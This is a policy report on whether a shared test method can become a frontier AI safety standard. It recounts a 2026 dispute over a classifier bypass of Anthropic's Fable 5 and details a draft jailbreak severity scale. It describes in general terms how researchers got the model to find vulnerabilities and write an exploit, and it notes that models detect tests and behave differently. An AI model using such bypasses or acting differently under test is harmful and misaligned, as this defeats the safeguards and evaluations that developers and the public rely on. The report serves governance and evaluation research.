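# Can a Shared Test Method Become the Standard for Frontier AI Safety, and Who Sets It?

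## What makes a test method a standard

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers test them for abilities and behaviours that could lead to serious harm, such as helping someone break into a power company's network or grow a dangerous pathogen. These tests are called evaluations, and their results help determine whether a model goes on sale and with what protections. Each developer mostly chooses its own tests, runs them in its own way and draws its own conclusions, so results are hard to compare between companies.

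In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US government began working on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks, after a dispute over how serious one was. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past the safeguards meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, noting that there was no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. Can a method that began this way become the standard for every leading developer, and who would then control it?

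The question of what makes a test method a standard has become more pressing as outside auditing spreads, because auditors need something to audit against. In September 2026 a group of developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing partly as rigorous third-party evaluation "against relevant standards", but few such standards exist for frontier models. The White House had finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest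 entirely on tests the companies produce or assessors they select. That is slightly too strong, since government institutes also test some models, but it describes most of the evidence the public sees.

Demand also comes from outside the United States. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) called for coordinated evaluations that yield "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the University of Cambridge. It reviewed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

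### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, leading AI developers' industry body for safety and security practice, defines safety evaluations broadly, as measuring "one or more safety-relevant capabilities or behaviors" of a model or system. Three kinds of test fit this definition.

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw the ability out. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, the strongest version is the "maximal capability evaluation". Testers work on the model before its safeguards are added, and may give it tools, refine their prompts or train it further. They are meant to have a particular attacker in mind, such as someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much. A related test, the uplift study, measures what the model adds to a person's abilities. One group gets the model, a control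 group gets only web search, and both attempt steps from a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the extra risk.

Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, which researchers often call its propensity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a user who innocently asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. A bad answer could hurt someone, and the tester wants to know whether the model's reply makes harm more or less likely. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, likewise treats capability and propensity as separate properties.

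Safeguard tests try to get past a model's protections. For example, a tester might use adversarial prompts to see whether the finished product will give information that helps someone create a novel pathogen. The Forum recommends repeating these tests whenever the developer trains the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system, because any of those changes can create a way around the protections.

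A single model can be very good at hacking, disinclined to do it for a stranger, and poorly defended against a clever prompt. A reader told that the model "passed its safety evaluation" would not know which of these properties had been tested. The term is also ambiguous because the Forum counts capability tests as safety evaluations, while Anthropic's guidance uses it only for tests of propensity.

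Anthropic's draft scale belongs with the safeguard tests, but it covers only part of that area. It grades individual weaknesses after someone has found them, and does not measure how many remain or how capable the underlying model is. Even if every developer adopted it, the industry would still have no common way to measure capability or behaviour.

### Method, threshold and consequence

People who call for a "standard" for AI testing may want a method, a threshold, or a consequence. A method specifies which tasks and tools to use, how much effort to put in, and how to score the results. A threshold is the result that requires action. A consequence is what happens then, including who can enforce it.

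The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, compared the frameworks in which a dozen developers describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Many describe similar approaches, including threat modelling (working out who might do what harm, and how), red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws) and dangerous capability evaluations. The OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft frameworks all cover cyberattacks and use the labels "High" and "Critical", but in the versions compared, the labels had different consequences.

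| Developer | Response at "High" | Response at "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apply security controls and safeguards | Halt further development until safeguards and security controls meet a stricter standard |
| Meta | Do not release | Stop development |
| Microsoft | Carry out further review and mitigation | Carry out further review and mitigation |

If the three companies ran the same hacking test on one model and got the same score, they could still disagree about whether it amounted to "High", because each defines its levels in its own words. Even if they agreed, OpenAI's framework would allow release behind safeguards, while Meta's, as summarised, would not. The type of threshold also varies among developers. xAI and Magic tie theirs to scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), while most developers describe a level of danger in prose. According to the *International AI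 Safety Report 2026*, such frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

The draft jailbreak scale is a method for sorting jailbreaks into five levels, and it requires no response to any of them. This probably makes it easier to agree on. A developer and a government can both rate a jailbreak "High" without the government giving up any power to demand action or the developer agreeing to comply. But their agreement would not settle what either must do about the jailbreak. It may also not last if the levels later carry penalties, because anyone facing a penalty would have a reason to dispute the scoring.

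### How a method becomes a standard

Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, distinguish standards from regulations by whether compliance is mandatory. A standard gives explicit, often technical, prescriptions, but nobody has to follow them until a law or regulation adopts the standard. Büthe and Mattli focus on product standards and describe four ways these develop, which lead to three kinds of standard.

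A de facto standard is one that most parties follow because departing from it is costly, though no law requires it. It can emerge when private specifications compete and one wins, as Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc did. It can also emerge when several public agencies each write a specification and one prevails, for example because its agency controls access to the most attractive market and producers want a single design worldwide. Gregory Tassey noted in a 2000 paper for NIST, the US standards agency, that standardisation can and does occur without anyone formally issuing a standard.

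Recognised standards bodies produce consensus standards under open procedures. Technical experts draft each standard in working groups, the draft passes through several stages of comment, and adoption takes a supermajority vote. Anyone with a stake may in principle take part, but Büthe and Mattli observe that participants tend to be manufacturers and the firms that buy from them, with non-commercial interests under-represented. Their book *The New Global Rulers* examines who wins and loses from such rules, and treats the apparently technical work of writing them as political.

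A standard is legally binding when a public authority imposes it, whether the authority wrote the specification itself or adopted someone else's. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), if government institutes agreed that a given series of steps was the best way to test for some danger, and then wrote those steps into their domestic rules, "that would be a standard". Consensus standards already have a path into law, because World Trade Organization members must use international standards whenever possible as the technical basis for rules that affect market access.

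Expert agreement does not guarantee any of this. A "World Side Impact Dummy" for car crash tests, agreed on with American and European participation, appeared in June 2004. When Büthe and Mattli wrote six years later, American and European regulators were still using different dummies, and carmakers still had to run at least two sets of tests.

Farrell (2011), writing with Timothy Simcoe, listed four ways in which an industry arrives at compatible products: decentralised adoption, negotiation in a consensus body, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once. He also allowed for hybrids. Anthropic's work with the US government looks like a hybrid, an attempt to lead with some negotiation added, because Anthropic publishes a draft with the government's involvement and invites everyone else to comment. Nobody in AI testing holds the position that The Regulatory Review's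 *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) describes, in which a single private body is the uncontested focal point in its field and whatever it writes becomes the global rule.

The comparison with products also calls for caution because incompatible tests are harder to notice than incompatible parts. When fire destroyed much of Baltimore in the early twentieth century, crews from other cities brought hoses that did not fit the local hydrants, and most of them could only watch. Such an obvious mismatch creates pressure for a common design. Two incompatible AI evaluations, however, each still produce a number, and the numbers look comparable even when they are not. A developer's model also works just as well for its customers if its tests match nobody else's. Pressure to adopt a common method therefore has to come from elsewhere, most likely from governments, large buyers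 or courts.

Settling on a test method early also has a drawback. Tassey warned that standardisation can prolong an existing generation of technology by discouraging investment in the next. AI test methods become outdated quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes benchmarks on which many models now score near the maximum, and models that increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. An agreed method could soon measure very little if nobody revises it.

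### The bodies involved

In the United States the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) gave it a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), a copy of the same Associated Press story, described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, brings expertise in the attacks that cyber evaluations try to imitate. Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the government's science and technology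 department. An international network of such government institutes, which first met in November 2024, lets them run joint tests and compare methods.

Outside government, the Frontier Model Forum lists among its aims research that would enable "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". Independent evaluators test models or review a developer's evidence from outside the company. The best known is METR, a nonprofit to which Anthropic began giving employee-like access in October 2026. Huo (2026) reported many open questions about the science these groups rely on and their independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The formal standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and their national members, such as the British Standards Institution. By Büthe and Mattli's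 count, ISO and IEC together account for about 80 percent of international product standards.

### Four questions for judging a method

No standards body has defined when an AI test method counts as a de facto standard. The four questions below are working criteria written for this report, based on the definitions above.

1. Do most leading developers use it? Using a method means applying it to one's own models and reporting the result, which is more than endorsing it. The starting point was low. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had served to evaluate state-of-the-art models as of March 2024. They responded by running five benchmarks on 24 models themselves. Outsiders can do that with the public behaviour of a model already on sale. They cannot do it for a maximal capability test, which needs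 a version without safeguards, and for a closed model only the developer can supply one.

2. Do different testers get the same result? For red-teaming, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use. Benchmarks are easier to repeat, but a repeatable score can still mislead. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published by UK AISI, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models. Tests with different names were partly measuring the same thing.

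3. Does anyone besides the developer act on the result? A regulator might delay a release, a customer might decline to buy, an insurer might raise a premium. At the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk was acceptable.

4. Does departing from it cost anything? The cost need not be a fine. Büthe and Mattli point out that large buyers, government agencies included, may make compliance a condition of placing an order, and a developer that loses such an order has paid for its departure. If a company can drop the method the week it gives an unwelcome answer, and lose nothing, then what the industry has is a habit, however many companies share it.

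## How a dispute over one jailbreak led to a proposed common scale

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. By Friday night Anthropic had taken both offline. The idea of a common scale for jailbreaks came out of the negotiations to bring the models back.

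The dispute was over what counts as a safeguard failure. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the underlying model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore added classifiers to Fable 5, which are smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block it when they detect a dangerous request. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company set these to also block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this buffer a safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore have reached something dangerous, or only something harmless that Anthropic blocked out of caution.

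### The shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past the classifiers. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how the flaw could be exploited. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, posted on 12 June, described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

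Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on Thursday, 11 June. Fortune (2026) reported that officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Bessent met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others on Friday morning. Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

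The two sides describe those calls differently. Officials say they had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA), felt they had "proof", and urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the flaw. By their account, he asked for more time and information and made no commitment. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials neither begged nor asked, but set a 90-minute deadline to take the models down "with no details on the actual threat". Another Anthropic source, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said the company's leaders spoke with the administration after learning that it would impose the controls.

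Nearly everyone quoted about the calls was anonymous and had a stake in the dispute, so it is unclear whether officials offered Anthropic a voluntary way out. The accounts are consistent that Amodei wanted more information and did not agree to pull the model. The written evidence supports Anthropic's claim that it was given little detail. The company received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and said at once that the letter did not specify the national security concern. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Officials had given Anthropic some information by phone, though, since the company acknowledged receiving "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

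Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, or face civil and criminal penalties. US export law treats giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

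That seems to have been the intention. A US official told Axios that Amodei rang Lutnick that night after realising the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The Commerce Department had used a rule about foreign access to withdraw a product from the whole market. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), a congressional letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, said the order appeared to be a significant new use of powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

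### What the two sides disagreed about

Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a broader jailbreak that would free the model from all its safeguards. Anthropic later explained the distinction in more detail. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin, or slightly beyond it, without reaching the core harmful behaviours. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do a specific dangerous thing. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. At the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and Anthropic judged that every jailbreak reported by then was minor.

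This was a somewhat generous reading of Amazon's result. In its published list of uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block, Anthropic classed exploit development as high-risk and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Amazon's researchers had obtained one demonstration of an exploit, but Anthropic's 12 June statement mentioned only the identification of a few known, minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a good case that the exploit was of little use to an attacker, but a weaker one for its source's claim to Axios that the episode showed no flaw in the safety systems.

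Officials based their public case more on the failure itself and Anthropic's reaction to it than on damage. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the main issue was the company's "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official made a similar complaint to Fox Business. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, rejected the idea that the jailbreak was simple or not serious.

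One reasonable argument for the government's position does not depend on how harmful this bypass was. Anthropic had relied on its safeguards when it sold a dangerous model to the public. If an outside team could get past them within days, a determined attacker might get much further in a few months. But before launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Given that evidence, one narrow bypass should probably have changed the assessment of the safeguards only a little.

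The next disagreement was about what attackers could already do without Fable 5. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

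Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reached a similar view after reading Amazon's report. She had worked at Microsoft and held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). She had also given technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". CyberScoop quoted her denying that the technique was a guardrail bypass and calling such work "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". In her view, the controls took a good tool away from defenders, who find, fix and test flaws every day.

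Moussouris was an outsider, but Anthropic had given her the report and asked her to review it. She also went further than the company, which called the technique a bypass and began blocking it. Dozens of security experts shared her main conclusion. They signed an open letter on 15 June asking the administration to lift the controls, and argued that other leading models had the same issue.

These comparisons are good evidence about the flaws Amazon reported but weaker evidence about the technique, which might draw out harder findings from other code. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published account does not describe an attempt to push the technique further. The comparison with other models can also support opposite policies. If every leading model can do the same thing, restricting Fable 5 alone achieves little, as the experts argued, but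 it might equally be a reason to worry about all of them, as Jassy did.

The last disagreement was about what a government can reasonably demand. Anthropic had said at launch that it suspected no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that it expected someone would eventually find a universal one for Fable 5. The company argued that a rule of recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The officials Politico quoted wanted only this bypass fixed, or access paused until it was. But without a way to grade jailbreaks, developers could not know which ones would lead to an order like that of 12 June.

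### Other reasons given for the controls

The government may have been concerned about more than a jailbreak. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported that the White House acted after suspicions arose that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the controls, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, which relied on reporting by the news site Semafor. Later that month, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described a related worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company.

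Some of the official documents fit this explanation. Lutnick's first letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and when he relaxed the controls, he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that goods end up with the wrong recipient. The public evidence does not show how much weight officials gave to China and how much to the jailbreak. This matters for the scale's usefulness, because a severity rating for jailbreaks would not help with a dispute over which partners should have access.

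Others suspected politics. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner said the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, CyberScoop reported. Sacks said the earlier feud had nothing to do with the decision.

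### The talks in Washington

Tom Brown, an Anthropic cofounder, held long calls with Lutnick and Cairncross over the weekend. On Monday, 15 June, the company sent senior researchers and safeguards specialists to the Commerce Department. Commerce staff led the technical discussions, and the NSA, the Treasury, Cairncross and the White House's science and technology office took part.

Much of the work concerned the fix. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already resolved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough, and the company made more. The result was a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after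 the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's report of CAISI's opinion, and it seems slightly at odds with the official's account, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have a weakness that testers want fixed.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it, a user who fails to get this help from Fable 5 may get it from the weaker model instead. So the fix made Fable 5's safeguards work as Anthropic had said they would, but it probably did little to limit what attackers could do. The government accepted a fix that works almost all of the time, which suggests that it was not demanding perfect resistance.

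While the repairs were under way, the two sides also began discussing how to judge future cases. On 18 June, Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) cited two anonymous officials who said the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework to assess the severity of security flaws in new models and guide possible government intervention. The common benchmarks would cover how far a jailbreak had bypassed the safeguards, which capabilities it exposed and what the practical consequences were. Politico also reported that the negotiations reflected an understanding that no model can be completely immune, which Anthropic had argued in its defence from the start. Neither the company nor the White House immediately commented.

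Axios reported that OpenAI was not privy to these discussions and was holding separate daily talks with the government about releasing GPT-5.6. Anthropic was the only developer involved in the framework at this stage, and the government was keeping its flagship product off the market. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to propose something quickly, and other developers had no opportunity to object.

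### What was agreed, and by whom

The controls were lifted in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions, including companies and government agencies, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but he did not elaborate. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

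On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported on a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the controls after Anthropic had made several commitments, including to detect and address security risks proactively. DW also reported that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on an AI protocol. These commitments are broad, and the published accounts of the letters do not show that Commerce required Anthropic to write a jailbreak scale or made any particular rating a condition of release.

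Anthropic was more specific about what it was offering. In its post of 30 June it made four commitments, which it described as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

- For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before broad release.
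- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the appropriate agencies, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that they can be tested independently.
- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities, and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a "shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard" for frontier developers.

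The last of these is much wider than a jailbreak scale, and Anthropic promised only to work towards it. The commitments overlap with what Lutnick said the company had agreed to, but Anthropic presented them as its own. It is unclear what would happen if Anthropic broke one, but it could hardly assume there would be no consequences, because Lutnick had kept the power to tighten the terms in his letter of 26 June.

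Anthropic presented the jailbreak framework as an industry project in a separate part of the same post. It said it was drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and invited other developers to join. It listed no government agency among the drafters. When it published the draft scale in early July, it wrote that it was building the framework from its own experience, with feedback from industry partners and the government. It did not say which parts each partner had written or whether any had formally endorsed the text.

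The published draft differs from what Politico had described two weeks earlier. The officials spoke of something the White House and Anthropic were making together, partly to guide government intervention. Anthropic published a company draft with government feedback, and it discussed how developers would respond. Anthropic said, for example, that it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. Both descriptions may be accurate, if the idea took shape in the talks and Anthropic then wrote the draft. But the draft does not specify when a government should step in, which was the question that caused the trouble in June.

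The criteria changed as well. Anthropic's draft rates a jailbreak on four: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can obtain it. The first matches the argument Anthropic had made since 12 June, and a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other features. An official concerned mainly that a promised safeguard had failed would find little in the scale that reflects that concern. The first criterion is still defensible, because Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter had reasoned in much the same way, and it is hard to see how anyone could rate danger sensibly without asking what attackers can already do. But Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and the scale it wrote would probably have favoured its side.

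There is no known public record of any government agency adopting Anthropic's scale. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the framework on its page as an early draft and named no agency that used it. Neither Lutnick's phrase about "protocols and standards" nor the feedback that Anthropic credits to the government amounts to adoption. Private use is harder to rule out. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies will see the details of the White House's unpublished testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains Anthropic's scale or some version of it.

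## How the jailbreak severity scale works

Anthropic's July 2026 draft proposes a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels: CJS-0 (None, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The idea for the scale comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10.

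### The four axes

A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what it gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem. The table combines the draft's wording with Anthropic's earlier description from 30 June, which the Resilient Cyber newsletter reproduced in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

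| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works, on the first or second try |
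| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the jailbreak's output helps an expert hacker or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models someone needs to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak that takes a very patient prompter to operate, but produces work an expert hacker would value, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

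The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred supposed flaws and only five are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the five. The draft lowers the score in such cases because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

Discoverability depends partly on what people do with a technique after finding it. If a researcher posts a confidential technique online, its score can rise from 0 to the maximum even though neither the model nor the technique has changed. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle position between public and specialist techniques, for those that a standard red-team effort would find.

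### From four scores to one level

The rater first scores capability gain, which has a maximum of 4. If that score is zero, the rater stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. According to Mitchell, a total of zero counts as informational and the highest totals fall into CJS-4. Mitchell also reported two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input fields), of the kind found in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

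Raters may use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but never to lower it. The draft gives three possible reasons for raising it: the model has produced something severe enough on its own to need a response, the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other known findings. It also allows other reasons.

The draft does not make clear whether a rater may raise a CJS-0. It ends the scoring when capability gain is zero, but it also describes the calculated level as a floor that a rater can go above. An official worried mainly about a failed safeguard might want to raise the level in this case.

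### Why the same finding can drop to zero

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library used by Java applications worldwide. Researchers discovered it in December 2021, and NIST gave it a CVSS score of 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024).

The draft's appendix gives three hypothetical cases in which someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The attacker gets something unavailable elsewhere, so capability gain is above zero and the rater goes on to the other axes. The third case involves a present-day model. Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it, so capability gain is zero, the rater stops scoring, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

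A jailbreak's rating can drop to zero even though the model behaves the same way, because the rating depends on the tools an attacker already has, which Anthropic calls the baseline. The CJS scale describes what a jailbreak adds to those tools, so a rating means little without a date and some indication of which tools the rater compared it with. CVSS describes the flaw itself, and a server running a vulnerable library does not become safer when more people learn how to attack it. The CJS rule against lowering a level does not prevent the drop to zero, because the drop comes from a new calculation and not from a rater's discretion. The draft sets no schedule for recalculating old ratings.

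The 2021 case also shows why raters need to be able to assign a higher level than the total score indicates. If the technique found only Log4Shell and a trusted researcher kept the technique confidential, it would score 0 for both breadth and discoverability. The total would probably understate the danger of an unknown way into so much software. The draft gives a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as an example of a finding that could justify a higher level.

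### How much one point matters

A hypothetical case shows how sensitive the result is. A jailbreak gives attackers a slight advantage, works on many tasks, needs little skill and is fairly easy to find. The example assumes that all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and that the levels divide the possible totals evenly: 1 to 4 is Low, 5 to 8 Medium, 9 to 12 High and 13 to 16 Critical. These bands are illustrative and are not Anthropic's conversion table.

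| Version of the case | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | High |
| One point less breadth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | High |
| Technique kept confidential | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | Medium |
| No capability gain | 0 | – | – | – | – | Informational |

In this example, lowering breadth by one point doesn't change the severity level, and making the technique confidential lowers it by one level. Lowering capability gain by one point lowers it by three levels. Different bands would change the exact levels, but under any bands the other three axes stop counting when capability gain drops from 1 to 0.

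The judgement that matters most is therefore whether a jailbreak gives attackers a small advantage or none, and it may also be the hardest to make. In the June dispute, Anthropic's tests on weaker models supported a score of 0, but someone who suspected that the technique would also produce harder findings might have scored it 1 or higher.

### Who decides what attackers already have

The draft's baseline includes scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed software unexpected input to make it fail), public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Anthropic's June wording added weaker AI models. Nobody is assigned to keep a list, so each rater decides which tools count. A developer rating its own model's jailbreak has an incentive to count more tools, because that makes the capability gain smaller.

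It is particularly unclear whether another company's model counts as an existing tool if it also has to be jailbroken. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models and the same technique works on both. Each developer could point to the other's model as an existing tool and rate the jailbreak of its own model zero. Both ratings would look reasonable, yet attackers would have a capability they would lose if both companies fixed the problem. A developer that released a strong model with weak safeguards would also lower the ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks while making the world more dangerous. The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, similarly describes frontier AI as only as safe as its weakest model.

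There are still good reasons to use a moving baseline. The security experts argued in June against restricting a single model when others can do the same. A fixed baseline would also become outdated quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice later. Anthropic applies the same logic to its safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, while the company treats finding vulnerabilities that those models can find as low-risk.

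All raters can use the same baseline even if it changes over time. An outside body could publish a dated list of tools every few months, with a rule on whether jailbroken models count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) had already called the baseline problem an open question that might benefit from harmonised practice across the industry. The July draft does not resolve it, although the draft's first and most powerful axis depends on the answer.

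### Whether the scores can be added

The axis scores are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. A jailbreak that scores 4 for breadth is broader than one that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as broad, and a point of breadth may not represent the same severity as a point of discoverability. Adding ordinal scores treats all the steps as equal, but many rating systems do it anyway. For example, Drupal, a website software project, gives each security flaw up to 25 points and converts the total into a named band (*Security risk levels defined*).

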